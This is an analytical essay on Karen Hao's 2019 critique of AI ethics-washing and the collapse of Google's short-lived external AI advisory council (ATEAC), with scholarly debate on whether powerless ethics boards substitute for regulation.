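# Karen Hao's 2019 essay on AI ethics-washing and the collapse of Google's advisory council

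## What the essay said and what it was answering

Ethics-washing is when an organisation uses ethical language, principles or committees to gain credit or avoid regulation while carrying on as before. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the older name for hollow environmental claims, and the scholar Ben Wagner had brought it into debates on technology policy by 2018. On 27 December 2019 Karen Hao, then the AI reporter at MIT Technology Review, published a short year-end essay titled *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something*. She complained that the people who build AI had spent a year talking about ethics and had changed very little. Her sharpest example was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of eight outsiders that the company announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved on 4 April.

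Hao trained as a mechanical engineer and worked at a Silicon Valley start-up before she became a journalist. In WiDS Worldwide's *Covering AI and Ethics Washing in the Tech Industry*, she says she switched careers because, although her colleagues cared about using technology for social change, she found that nothing in the business rewarded them for it.

### The bad year before

The essay opens with events from 2018, when Hao had just started covering AI. A Tesla crashed on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and killed its driver. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Audits showed that commercial face recognition performed terribly on dark-skinned people, but large technology companies kept selling it, including to the police. Hao does not name the audits. The best known is Gender Shades. Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, wrote in VentureBeat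 (2020) that it found higher error rates for women and people of colour in software from Microsoft and IBM.

Hao's passage on Google also alludes to another controversy of that year, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google won its contract in September 2017 and, according to The Intercept (2018), tried to conceal it by going through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played the work down as a $9 million job, while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. After the news came out in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the 18-month contract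 would end in March 2019 and that there would be no follow-up contract.

The employees had wanted Google to do more than end one contract. In their petition, which Fortune (2018) quoted in May, they told chief executive Sundar Pichai to "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Pichai did the first two. On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, with seven objectives (be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be accountable to people and so on) and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

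- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

This is looser than what the petition asked for. Under the first exclusion, Google could still go ahead where it saw a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second does not clearly rule out software that sorts footage for the people who pick targets, which is roughly what Maven was. Contractors are not mentioned. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

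Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that he did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping to them. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could prevent another Maven, but also reported that campaigners against autonomous weapons welcomed the pledge.

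Many other organisations were also writing principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the guidelines that companies, research institutes and public bodies had issued over five years. They found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility and privacy, but differed on what those words meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they collected 84 documents; transparency appeared in 87% of them and privacy in only 56%.

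### The argument, step by step

Hao opens with a wish she made at the start of 2019, that the AI community would stop treating AI like magic and take responsibility for creating, applying and regulating it ethically. By December the wish had, in a way, come true. Dozens of organisations had produced guidelines, companies had set up responsible-AI teams and showed them off to the press, and it was hard to find an AI conference without a session on privacy, marginalised communities or disinformation.

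Hao claims that many organisations' ethics guidelines "remain vague and hard to implement" and that few companies can show tangible changes in how they evaluate and approve AI products. She defines ethics-washing as a trap "where genuine action gets replaced by superficial promises".

That definition does not depend on motive. A company full of sincere people could ethics-wash in Hao's sense if its promises took the place of action. Other critics had gone further. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, had warned in 2018 that ethical codes might deflect criticism without ceding any power over how companies build technology. A week before Hao's essay, The Intercept (2019) published an article arguing that corporate "ethical AI" served to keep legal regulation away. That accusation is more serious and, unlike Hao's, requires evidence about intentions.

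Of her two claims, the one about guidelines has held up well. Four months after the essay, Haas and Gießler (2020) reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* that an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO, had passed 160 guidelines, only a fraction of which had enforcement mechanisms. CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI* puts that fraction at ten documents. Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 of the major guidelines and concluded that they mostly did not affect decisions in AI work.

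The claim about companies is harder to check. Hao cites no survey of how firms approve products, and counting enforcement clauses in published documents cannot establish what happens in internal reviews that outsiders never see. Her claim is a reporter's judgement, probably a fair one, but the essay provides only one case to test it on.

Hao's "most acute example" of the trap is Google, which she covers in two sentences. She writes that the company formed "a nominal AI ethics board with no actual veto power over questionable projects", that a couple of its members provoked controversy, and that a backlash immediately led to its dissolution. She does not name the council or its members, or mention Maven or the AI Principles in connection with it. She also treats two separate faults as one, since giving the board a veto would not necessarily have made its members acceptable to Google's employees.

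The harms from AI grew while the talk about ethics continued. Hao traces the spread of deepfakes to advances in generative adversarial networks that had impressed researchers in 2018. In these pairs of neural networks, one produces fake images and the other tries to detect them. People were now using deepfakes to target women, and the fakes were eroding trust in documentary evidence. Organisations kept training larger and more energy-intensive models even after new findings had shown how large deep learning's climate impact was. Scholars and journalists had also uncovered a class of hidden workers, including content moderators, data labellers and transcribers, whose working conditions were often brutal.

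Hao then turns to more hopeful developments, calling 2019 the year of the greatest grassroots pushback against harmful AI. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned public use of face recognition, and there was a federal bill to keep it out of public housing. Employees at Microsoft, Google and Salesforce had objected to their companies' part in tracking migrants and in drone surveillance. Hao also praises companies for putting more resources into protecting privacy and fighting disinformation, and researchers for working harder on bias. She was "touched and surprised" by how many keynotes, workshops and posters at the field's largest annual gathering dealt with real-world problems, which is slightly odd praise in an essay about the inadequacy of talk.

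### What Hao asked for

The essay is milder than readers often suggest when they summarise it as a demand for enforceable measures in place of boards and principles. Hao hopes that "industry and academia" will sustain the momentum of 2019 and make "concrete bottom-up and top-down changes that realign AI development". She does not mention legislators in that sentence, and she does not say who should check the changes or what should happen to a company that makes none. She never proposes abolishing ethics boards or withdrawing principles.

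If the trouble with Google's council was that it had no veto, as Hao complained, then one remedy is to give the next council a veto. That would be a real constraint on managers, though the company could still take it back.

Some of her examples support the stronger reading. A city ban on face recognition is a rule that someone other than the vendor applies, and the housing bill would have been another. She also praises experts and policymakers for drafting "thoughtful new legislation". These are the most concrete actions in the essay, so a reader would naturally take them as examples of what "actually do something" means. Her other examples of progress don't involve binding rules. Employee protest can work, as Maven showed, but it relies on pressure alone, and spending on privacy or research on bias is voluntary. Hao doesn't rank these kinds of progress, so the essay is best read as a call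 for any real action, of which law is one kind.

### Reception and Hao's later writing

The essay quickly found readers in the field, and Skynet Today's newsletter digest, *Last Week in AI News #46*, led with it. Kind gave the most generous assessment in an August 2020 VentureBeat article that divides ethical AI into three waves. Philosophers dominated the first, which produced 74 sets of principles between 2016 and 2019. Computer scientists led the second, with technical fixes for bias. Those in the third focused on power and justice and sought practical results, such as the Dutch court ruling that shut down an algorithmic fraud-detection system. Kind names two pieces that signalled the start of this third wave, Hao's essay and a paper by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti that criticised both ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing".

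"Heralded" is about right if it isn't taken to mean "caused". Kind credits the Black Lives Matter movement and the pandemic with giving the third wave its force. She also reads some later ideas back into the essay. The word "justice" does not appear in Hao's text, and "power" appears only in the phrase about the veto. Kind also criticizes weak boards more harshly than Hao does, describing the ethics advisory board for Britain's failed contact-tracing app as the "death knell for toothless ethical figureheads". Yet she counts it as progress that the ethics committee of the West Midlands police, also an advisory body, argued for dropping a tool that predicted violence.

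In January 2021, about a year after the essay, Hao wrote a sequel that shows her position had changed. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Five ways to make AI a greater force for good in 2021* (2021) reproduces its opening, in which she recalls having said that talk was not enough and reports that 2020 brought more action. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had banned or suspended sales of face recognition to law enforcement after the killing of George Floyd, and the research conference NeurIPS had begun to require an ethics statement with each paper. Hao counted these steps as action even though they were voluntary and neither was a law.

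ETV Bharat's *Five ways to make AI a greater force for good in 2021* (2021) carries a slightly cut version of her five proposals, which go well beyond the earlier hope. She wanted governments to fund AI research outside defence, so that companies would have less say over its direction. She wanted the field to pursue common-sense understanding rather than ever larger models, give marginalised researchers real influence, and involve the people subject to algorithms in designing them. Last, she wanted legislatures to pass some of the bills before them and "move away from the fiction of self-regulation". Readers tend to find this last demand in the 2019 essay, and here she makes it outright.

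She also took back some of her earlier praise. The Spanish edition, *Cinco pasos que la IA debería dar en 2021 para volverse «buena»* (Hao, 2021), keeps a passage on the December 2019 NeurIPS meeting, where a record number of women and minority speakers changed the tone of the event. She had applauded the community for this at the time, but Google's ousting of Timnit Gebru, one of the few prominent Black women in AI research, later showed her how far it still had to go.

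Hao's view of ethics boards was less settled. In the same sequel, she wrote that the structure of Facebook's external oversight board could be worth emulating if the company let it make binding changes to content policy. Three months later she published a satirical glossary, *Big Tech's guide to talking about AI ethics*, which Currier (2021) excerpted. The glossary defines an "ethics board" as a group of advisers "without real power" and gives Google's ("canceled") and Facebook's ("still standing") as examples. Satire is weak evidence of her considered view, but in both pieces she judges a board by whether it can bind the company, as she did with Google's in 2019.

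Later that April she interviewed the scholar Kate Crawford for MIT Technology Review (2021). Crawford said that terms like "ethics" had lost their meaning and that people should talk about power instead of ethical principles. Hao did not make this claim herself, but her next question was how to move away from the ethics framing, not whether to. Crawford answered that regulation alone would not be enough, and that civil society groups and affected communities had to be involved.

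Power had become Hao's main subject by the time she published *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. She told Tech Policy Press that the book's argument about empire goes back to reporting she began in 2019, when she kept meeting companies with what she considered a colonial mindset. In the book she returns to the essay's subject of hidden workers, describing contractors in Kenya who sorted graphic material for OpenAI. She also returns to unenforced commitments, arguing that OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is so vague that its leaders can reinterpret it whenever they need to. She had said much the same of corporate guidelines in 2019, when she still hoped that the industry would fix its own problems.

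## The nine days of Google's advisory council

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced ATEAC, the council that Hao criticised, on Tuesday 26 March 2019. He was speaking at EmTech Digital, a San Francisco conference run by Hao's magazine, MIT Technology Review.

### What Google announced

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Walker's blog post of the same day, presented the council as an addition to the internal process through which Google applied its AI Principles. Its members would consider "some of Google's most complex challenges", such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would serve during 2019 and meet four times, starting in April, and would speak for themselves, not for their institutions. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

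Walker did not give the council any power over projects. He did not promise that Google would follow its advice or reply to it, and he did not explain how the company had picked the members. On stage he sounded a little more open, saying he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2019). Letting the council choose its topics had some value, but ATEAC was still an advisory body, and Google was free to ignore its opinions.

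Five of the eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University studied the economics of privacy. Bubacarr Bah of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa worked on applied mathematics, and De Kai of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology worked on machine translation. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath had worked intermittently on AI ethics since 1996, and Luciano Floridi of Oxford was a philosopher of information. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

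### The objections to James and Gibbens

Complaints about James began the same day. PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019) collected some of her tweets, two of them less than a week old. In a 20 March tweet about a UN commission on women, she objected to changing "the definition of women to include men". On 21 March she wrote that the Equality Act, a bill that would have banned discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, "would open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". James also supported Donald Trump's border wall and had tweeted that "dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" were crossing the border every day.

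Her critics had more evidence than a few tweets. Heritage was campaigning against the Equality Act that spring, and Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role* cites a Heritage article claiming that the bill would "enable sexual assault". Walker's post described Heritage as focusing on free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom and national defence. The longer biographies that Google (2019) released include a fifth item, "traditional American values", the one closest to what people were objecting to. Walker may have cut it only for length.

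Critics objected to Gibbens's ties to military work. She headed a drone company with defence customers, and Google gave her a council seat in the same month that its Project Maven contract was due to end. She had trained at the US Air Force Academy and managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military surveillance drone. She had also founded a charity concerned with digital ethics, but this did little to win over people who had spent 2018 protesting against drone work. She became the subject of a separate petition, according to a Vox article excerpted in Currier's *Kelsey Piper, Vox; Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*. Vox also noted that James and Gibbens were two of the three women on the council.

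On Twitter that first day, Bryson offered one explanation for why Google picked them. She said she had challenged Google before about some of its associations, and that the company said it needed diversity to be "convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP". MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) also suggested that the appointments might have been meant to appease right-wing critics, since Sundar Pichai met Trump at about the same time and Trump tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness". The timing alone is weak evidence, and Bryson's tweet is stronger because she was reporting what Google had told her. In the same exchange she said of James, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people".

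Some observers distrusted the council from the start. On 27 March, before anyone had left the council or signed a letter against it, The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) placed it among the corporate boards that critics were already accusing of "ethicswashing".

### From the first withdrawal to the closure

Acquisti was the first to leave, tweeting that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI but did not believe that this was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". MIT Technology Review dates the tweet to 30 March, while *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) dates it to 31 March. He gave no other reason and declined to comment further, so we can only guess, though reasonably, that he left because of James's appointment.

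On Monday 1 April, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. Gizmodo reprinted it in full. The employees called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and argued that by appointing her, Google was endorsing her views as a valid contribution to its decisions. The person who took credit for the appointment had defended it as "diversity of thought", and the employees said this defense weaponized the language of diversity.

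The employees also argued that AI's potential harms "are not evenly distributed" and follow historical patterns of discrimination. They cited systems that don't recognise trans people, don't "hear" more feminine voices or don't "see" women of colour, and others used to enhance police surveillance, profile immigrants and automate weapons. They concluded that representatives of vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about AI. Google had instead chosen someone they considered committed to "trans erasure".

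This part of the letter connects James's politics to the council's work. Walker had named fairness in machine learning as one of the council's topics, and working on fairness means deciding how much errors affecting each group matter. PinkNews recalled that in October 2017 critics had found that Google language software gave negative scores to phrases such as "I'm homosexual" and "gay bar". An adviser's opinion of gay people could plausibly affect how seriously she took such a fault.

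But the employees did not show that James held any view about AI, and one member of an eight-person panel with no power could not have done much damage. They seem to have objected to the honour of her appointment at least as much as to the influence it gave her. One wrote on an internal Google platform that James "doesn't deserve a Google-legitimized platform", according to MIT Technology Review.

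The letter did not mention Gibbens, call for the council to close or ask for it to have a veto, although the lack of a veto was the first fault Hao named in December. Its outside supporters included Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades audit of face recognition; Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the co-founders of AI Now; and the writer Naomi Klein. Liz Fong-Jones, who had co-founded the employee group Trans@Google and left the company earlier that year, also signed. She told Kowitt that employees had been asking Google to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite.

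Sources give different numbers of signatures because the list kept growing and some counts include people outside Google. The letter's backers said it opened with 580 names, from inside and outside the company. At 5:30 pm Eastern time on 1 April, MIT Technology Review counted 855 Google employees and 143 others. On 4 April, the day the council closed, the organisers claimed over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters. The following day, Gizmodo's *Google Gives Up on AI Ethics (Board)* reported around 2,500 signatures. A few days after that, O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported more than 2,400 employees. James later reported "more than 2,500" signatures, which is right if outsiders are included. More employees had signed the Maven letter, but this one reached about half that number in only four days.

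Floridi's college, Exeter, reported in *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) that he was "excited" to join, but he had not known in advance who the other members would be. On Wednesday 3 April, he called the decision to ask for James's advice "a grave error" in a Facebook post, which Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted at length. He hoped that she would resign, and he had recommended that Google remove her if she didn't.

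He himself stayed on the council. Resignation might become the only solution, he wrote, but he was "not convinced that resigning before even trying is the best course of action". The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) also quotes his promise to "support the voice of reason and knowledge" there. Bryson had taken a similar position earlier in the week, telling The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James in meetings.

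On Thursday 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council, and it added the same announcement to the top of Walker's post: "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted." The company said it was "going back to the drawing board" and would find "different ways of getting outside opinions". It did not mention James, Gibbens or the letter.

Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, and the council never met. People often say it lasted a week, and Gizmodo put it at less than one. The Vox report excerpted in MediaWell's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* was closer, with "barely more than one week".

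### The meeting that did not happen

Bryson is the main source for what the council would have done at its first meeting. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post published soon after the closure, she wrote that the members were due to meet within a few weeks to "stress test" Google's internal draft policy on face recognition. They were to spend a full day on it, which she estimated was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them all year. The people she spoke to at the company seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do.

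Bryson already wanted to ask them whether Google's policy covered only faces or also covered other ways software can learn about people, such as from their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, the way they use a pen on a tablet, and what they write. Her question was a good one because a policy limited to faces could leave a company free to identify or profile the same people by other means.

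She also reported how Google said it had chosen the members. It wanted people who:

- knew things that Google did not know or do in-house
- were diverse across broad spectrums, though none of them was there to represent a particular class of people
- would be forceful, articulate and critical, and say exactly what they thought
- could nonetheless sit down together, listen, and change their minds when they learned something new

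Walker's post contains none of this, and one expert consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* thought the public discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its choices. The criteria make James's selection easier to understand. Google should probably have expected a row, since it had looked for people who would speak their minds regardless of the consequences. The criteria also seem to conflict with what Bryson had tweeted on the first day. If nobody was there to represent a group, it is hard to see how James's presence was supposed to convince Republicans.

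Bryson concluded that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted, and that everyone, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf people had attacked the council, would be less safe the following month than if it had met. The second claim is hard to accept, because nobody outside Google could read the draft policy and the company might have ignored the members' advice. Her account of the plan is more credible because it is specific. It shows that Google had prepared at least some real work for the council, which is evidence that it was more than a publicity exercise.

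### Why it failed, according to those involved

The letter's organisers believed the council failed because Google had given a seat to someone hostile to the people most at risk from AI, and they saw its end as a victory for those people. On 4 April they tweeted, "ATEAC is over, and we did this together", and thanked their supporters for their "unwillingness to compromise on hate". Common Dreams quoted Whittaker praising colleagues who demanded "tech ethics that center justice, not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". The letter had sought only James's removal, so the council's closure went further than the organisers had asked. But they had also wanted vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about AI, and the closure did not achieve that.

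James blamed intolerance in a Washington Post article that Heritage republished on 11 April, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019). She wrote that employees were alarmed at "a conservative invading their playground" and that Google had given in to "the mentality of a rage mob". The employees' hostility reminded her of being 12, when she was one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, and pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She said the other council members had lost the chance to question her about any contradiction between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

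Her history makes it harder to dismiss her as someone who had never thought about discrimination. But she did not discuss the tweets or the Equality Act, and she treated an objection to particular views about trans people and immigrants as an objection to conservatives in general. The article also gives some support to the theory that Google wanted political cover. James wrote that Heritage was concerned about reports of bias against conservatives in Google's search results, and that the invitation had reassured her. She asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left" now that it had dropped the council.

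Bryson directed her anger at Google. She told Forbes that the company had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", a remark Business Insider repeated. She had expected Google either to stand by a difficult decision or to correct it, and found it "incredible" when people told her it would bail out. On 5 April she tweeted that she had assumed Google must have some process for explaining or improving its decisions, "but I was wrong, and the people who called me naive were right."

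Of these explanations, Bryson's fits the sequence of events best. The employees and Floridi had asked Google to remove James, and James was willing to stay and argue. Google could have removed her or publicly defended its choice using the criteria it had given Bryson, but it did neither. Removing her would have offended the conservatives it apparently hoped to win over, and keeping her would have prolonged the fight with its staff. Closing the council let Google avoid that choice, but James's article shows that conservatives were angry anyway.

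Google's explanation was that the council could not "function as we wanted" in "the current environment". The company did not say what was wrong with the environment or what it had wanted the council to do. When Business Insider asked about Bryson's criticism, a Google spokesman sent the same statement.

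## Does a council without power amount to ethics-washing?

Google's council could not have stopped a single project, as Hao complained. But plenty of useful groups cannot stop anything, so a charge of ethics-washing needs more than that. Spelled out, the usual argument has three premises:

1. The council has no power to stop or change what the company does.
2. The company gains credit for having it.
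3. Because of that credit, lawmakers put off rules that would bind the company.

If all of this is true, the public would be better off without the council. A council that merely lacks power may waste its members' time, but it does no obvious harm.

### Ethics in place of law

Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that much of the debate about technology ethics provides "an easy alternative to government regulation". He blames governments as well as companies, since officials who are unable or unwilling to regulate can call for ethics instead. His corporate example is DeepMind, Google's London AI lab. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

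Wagner's other example is the European Commission, which planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it did not simply call for technology to respect those rights. Nobody can go to court over a breached guideline, so turning the rights into guidelines weakens them. The Commission threatened stricter rules but did not say when they would come. Wagner thinks that in practice companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before any rules became binding.

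He doesn't conclude that ethics is worthless. He sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake
- some form of independent outside oversight
- openness about how and why the organisation reached its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing those and not others
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
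- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, especially where the two conflict

The list does not include a veto, but ATEAC would still have fallen short, because Google planned to consult it on face recognition only after drafting a policy and gave it no oversight role.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines, makes a harsher accusation. The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, four days after Google closed its council. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for defining uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their candidates included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring and automated identification by face recognition. Industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable"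 appears in the final text. Companies held 23 of the group's 52 seats, or 26 with their lobbying associations, while ethics experts held four.

In slides dated 19 March, a week before Google announced ATEAC, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry dominated the guidelines. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a newspaper article in which Metzinger wrote that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Metzinger therefore sees ethics-washing as deliberate, a way for companies to postpone or prevent laws by debating ethics.

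Klöver and Fanta report one fact that supports his claim about delay. The same group was also supposed to recommend regulation, but it broke off that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the ethics guidelines on time. The ethics work did delay work on law in this case, although it delayed a committee's recommendations rather than a statute. Poor planning would explain the delay as well as a deliberate strategy would.

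Academics, as well as industry, influenced what was deleted. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems developing consciousness, disappeared after two academics, including Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher on Google's council, threatened to withdraw. In extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

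Not everyone accepts that motives matter this much. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) covers a dispute over $7.5 million that Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics centre. Metzinger said nobody believed the gift was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives. Lütge had an obvious interest in saying so, but he has a point, since a self-interested company can pay for good research. By the same standard, a company's sincerity doesn't guarantee that its council will change anything.

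None of this shows that ATEAC delayed any law. It lasted nine days, and Google got far more criticism than credit for it. Google may have hoped for credit and delay and failed to get them, but evidence about an expert group in Brussels can't show what Google's managers wanted.

### Advice without control

Bryson rejects the assumption that the council should have had power. She points out that it was an advisory council, "not an ethics board", and that nobody meant it to have executive control of Google. Its purpose was to bring in outside knowledge, so not every member needed to understand ethics, machine learning, or law.

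She also answers the worry about delay. Technology companies must obey the law when it comes, she writes, but they can't just wait for it. Google needed some policy on face recognition in the meantime, and that policy is likely to be better if critical outsiders have tested it.

This seems right but incomplete. Giving a veto to eight part-time outsiders who meet four times a year would be a strange way to run a large company, and nobody calls a firm's lawyers a sham because they can't overrule the chief executive. But companies listen to their lawyers largely because courts can punish them if they don't. ATEAC had no such enforcement behind it, so the value of its advice depended on Google's willingness to listen.

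Elettra Bietti defends ethics more broadly. In Bietti (2020), *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, and in a longer version for the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she accepts that companies use ethical language as a façade. But she thinks many of their critics make a different mistake, which she calls ethics bashing. They say we need law, justice or politics instead of ethics, but deciding what the law should forbid is itself a moral question.

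Her example is surveillance. One person objects to it because people who feel watched censor themselves, another because it leads to discrimination, and a third because secret monitoring disrespects people. They will want different laws. The first might accept some uses of data that help people pursue their goals, the second would try to reduce discriminatory effects, and the third might want a ban. A legislator who knows only that surveillance "feels creepy" can't choose between them. Rejecting ethical reasoning along with corporate ethics boards would leave critics unable to judge either companies or laws.

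Bietti is no friend of corporate ethics work, though, and she gives three moral arguments against most of it.

Bietti first argues that in-house ethics work does little good because the company pays for it and controls it, so it mainly benefits the company. Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances. Bietti credits IBM's 2020 retreat from face recognition to political pressure, not to the company's internal ethics process. These examples support her argument, but they are only examples, and she would probably never hear about an ethics team that quietly talked its managers out of a bad product.

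Bietti next argues that the intrinsic value of moral inquiry depends on the freedom to follow a question wherever it leads, which employers limit. If a face recognition system makes more errors on black people, for example, an ethics board may be free to recommend fixing the errors but not to ask whether the police should have the system at all. She says the problem is the scope of the inquiry, and that the people doing it may have excellent intentions. We don't know how far ATEAC's inquiry would have gone, though Bryson at least was planning to press Google on the scope of its policy.

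Finally, Bietti argues that even useful and honest ethics work can mislead the public. People see a respectable board dealing with a problem and stop asking whether the company should be pursuing the project at all. This argument is the closest to the usual charge of ethics-washing, but it fits ATEAC worst, because thousands of people who might never have thought about who advises Google on AI spent a week arguing about the council.

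### Putting law behind ethics

Wagner later put more weight on how ethics and law can help each other. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) still say that "shiny ethics boards" exist for political reasons, to prevent or limit regulation. But they think critics who defeat these boards still lose something if they go on believing that ethics and law must compete for control. In their view, ethics should be the law's "critical best friend", used to question the rules that legislators make, while the law stops powerful people from ignoring ethics.

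Delacroix and Wagner's model is British medicine. Under the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he or she did. Critics thought judges were handing their job to the profession. Delacroix and Wagner favour the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery's reply that the law protects doctors' discretion so that they can act on professional values, and that patients and the public should help to shape those values. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance was mainly a list of misbehaviour for which doctors could lose their registration. After that it set out what good practice requires. Mental health law puts lay members on the tribunals that review prolonged detention.

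Delacroix and Wagner contrast this with relying on the virtue of individuals. They recall that Eric Schmidt explained Google's old motto, "don't be evil", by saying that evil is whatever co-founder Sergey Brin "says is evil". They also complain that computing's professional bodies, such as the Association for Computing Machinery, do not specify meaningful consequences for members who break their codes. If these bodies won't impose sanctions, the state has to impose them.

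The analogy has an obvious gap, because a programmer expelled by the ACM can keep working, while a doctor who loses registration can't practise. Delacroix and Wagner recognise this problem and examine a Quebec bill that would have brought computing into engineering, with licensing requirements. But even a licence would govern only individual engineers, and someone else usually decides whether to sell face recognition to the police.

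There is some experimental evidence on what a code of ethics does without sanctions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked how they would respond. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM's newly updated code, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

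The study did find a hint that news stories might work better. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, reports that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

The main result is limited because the participants were saying what they would do in made-up situations, and failing to detect an effect in 168 people doesn't prove that there is none. However, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies in support of the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. The experiment also wasn't designed to capture whether engineers can act on their ethical concerns. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research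 by Widder and colleagues in which engineers who noticed ethical problems often had no power to deal with them, so even a code that persuaded every engineer at a company might not change the product.

The experiment can't show bad faith, because its finding would be the same whether the ACM wrote its code out of conviction or for show. So when a company's principles have no effect on its engineers, that is a reason to want something stronger, but not evidence that the company never meant them.

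### What the experts proposed

In April 2019, just after the council closed, MIT Technology Review asked experts what Google should do next. The fourteen whose answers it published disagreed about whether a better board was worth having.

Some wanted a board with real authority that worked in the open. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said that companies should disclose how they choose members and what the board does, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it gives moral guidance or just approves what the company wants. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board that could reject projects and that judged them by international human rights law. The philosopher Evan Selinger traced the problem to Google's AI Principles, which people in the field had told him were flexible enough that the company would not have to sacrifice long-term growth. He thought a board with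 robust powers would help, provided that it was also accountable. That condition is sensible, because a board that had a veto but never used it, and never had to explain why, would give Google better cover than ATEAC did.

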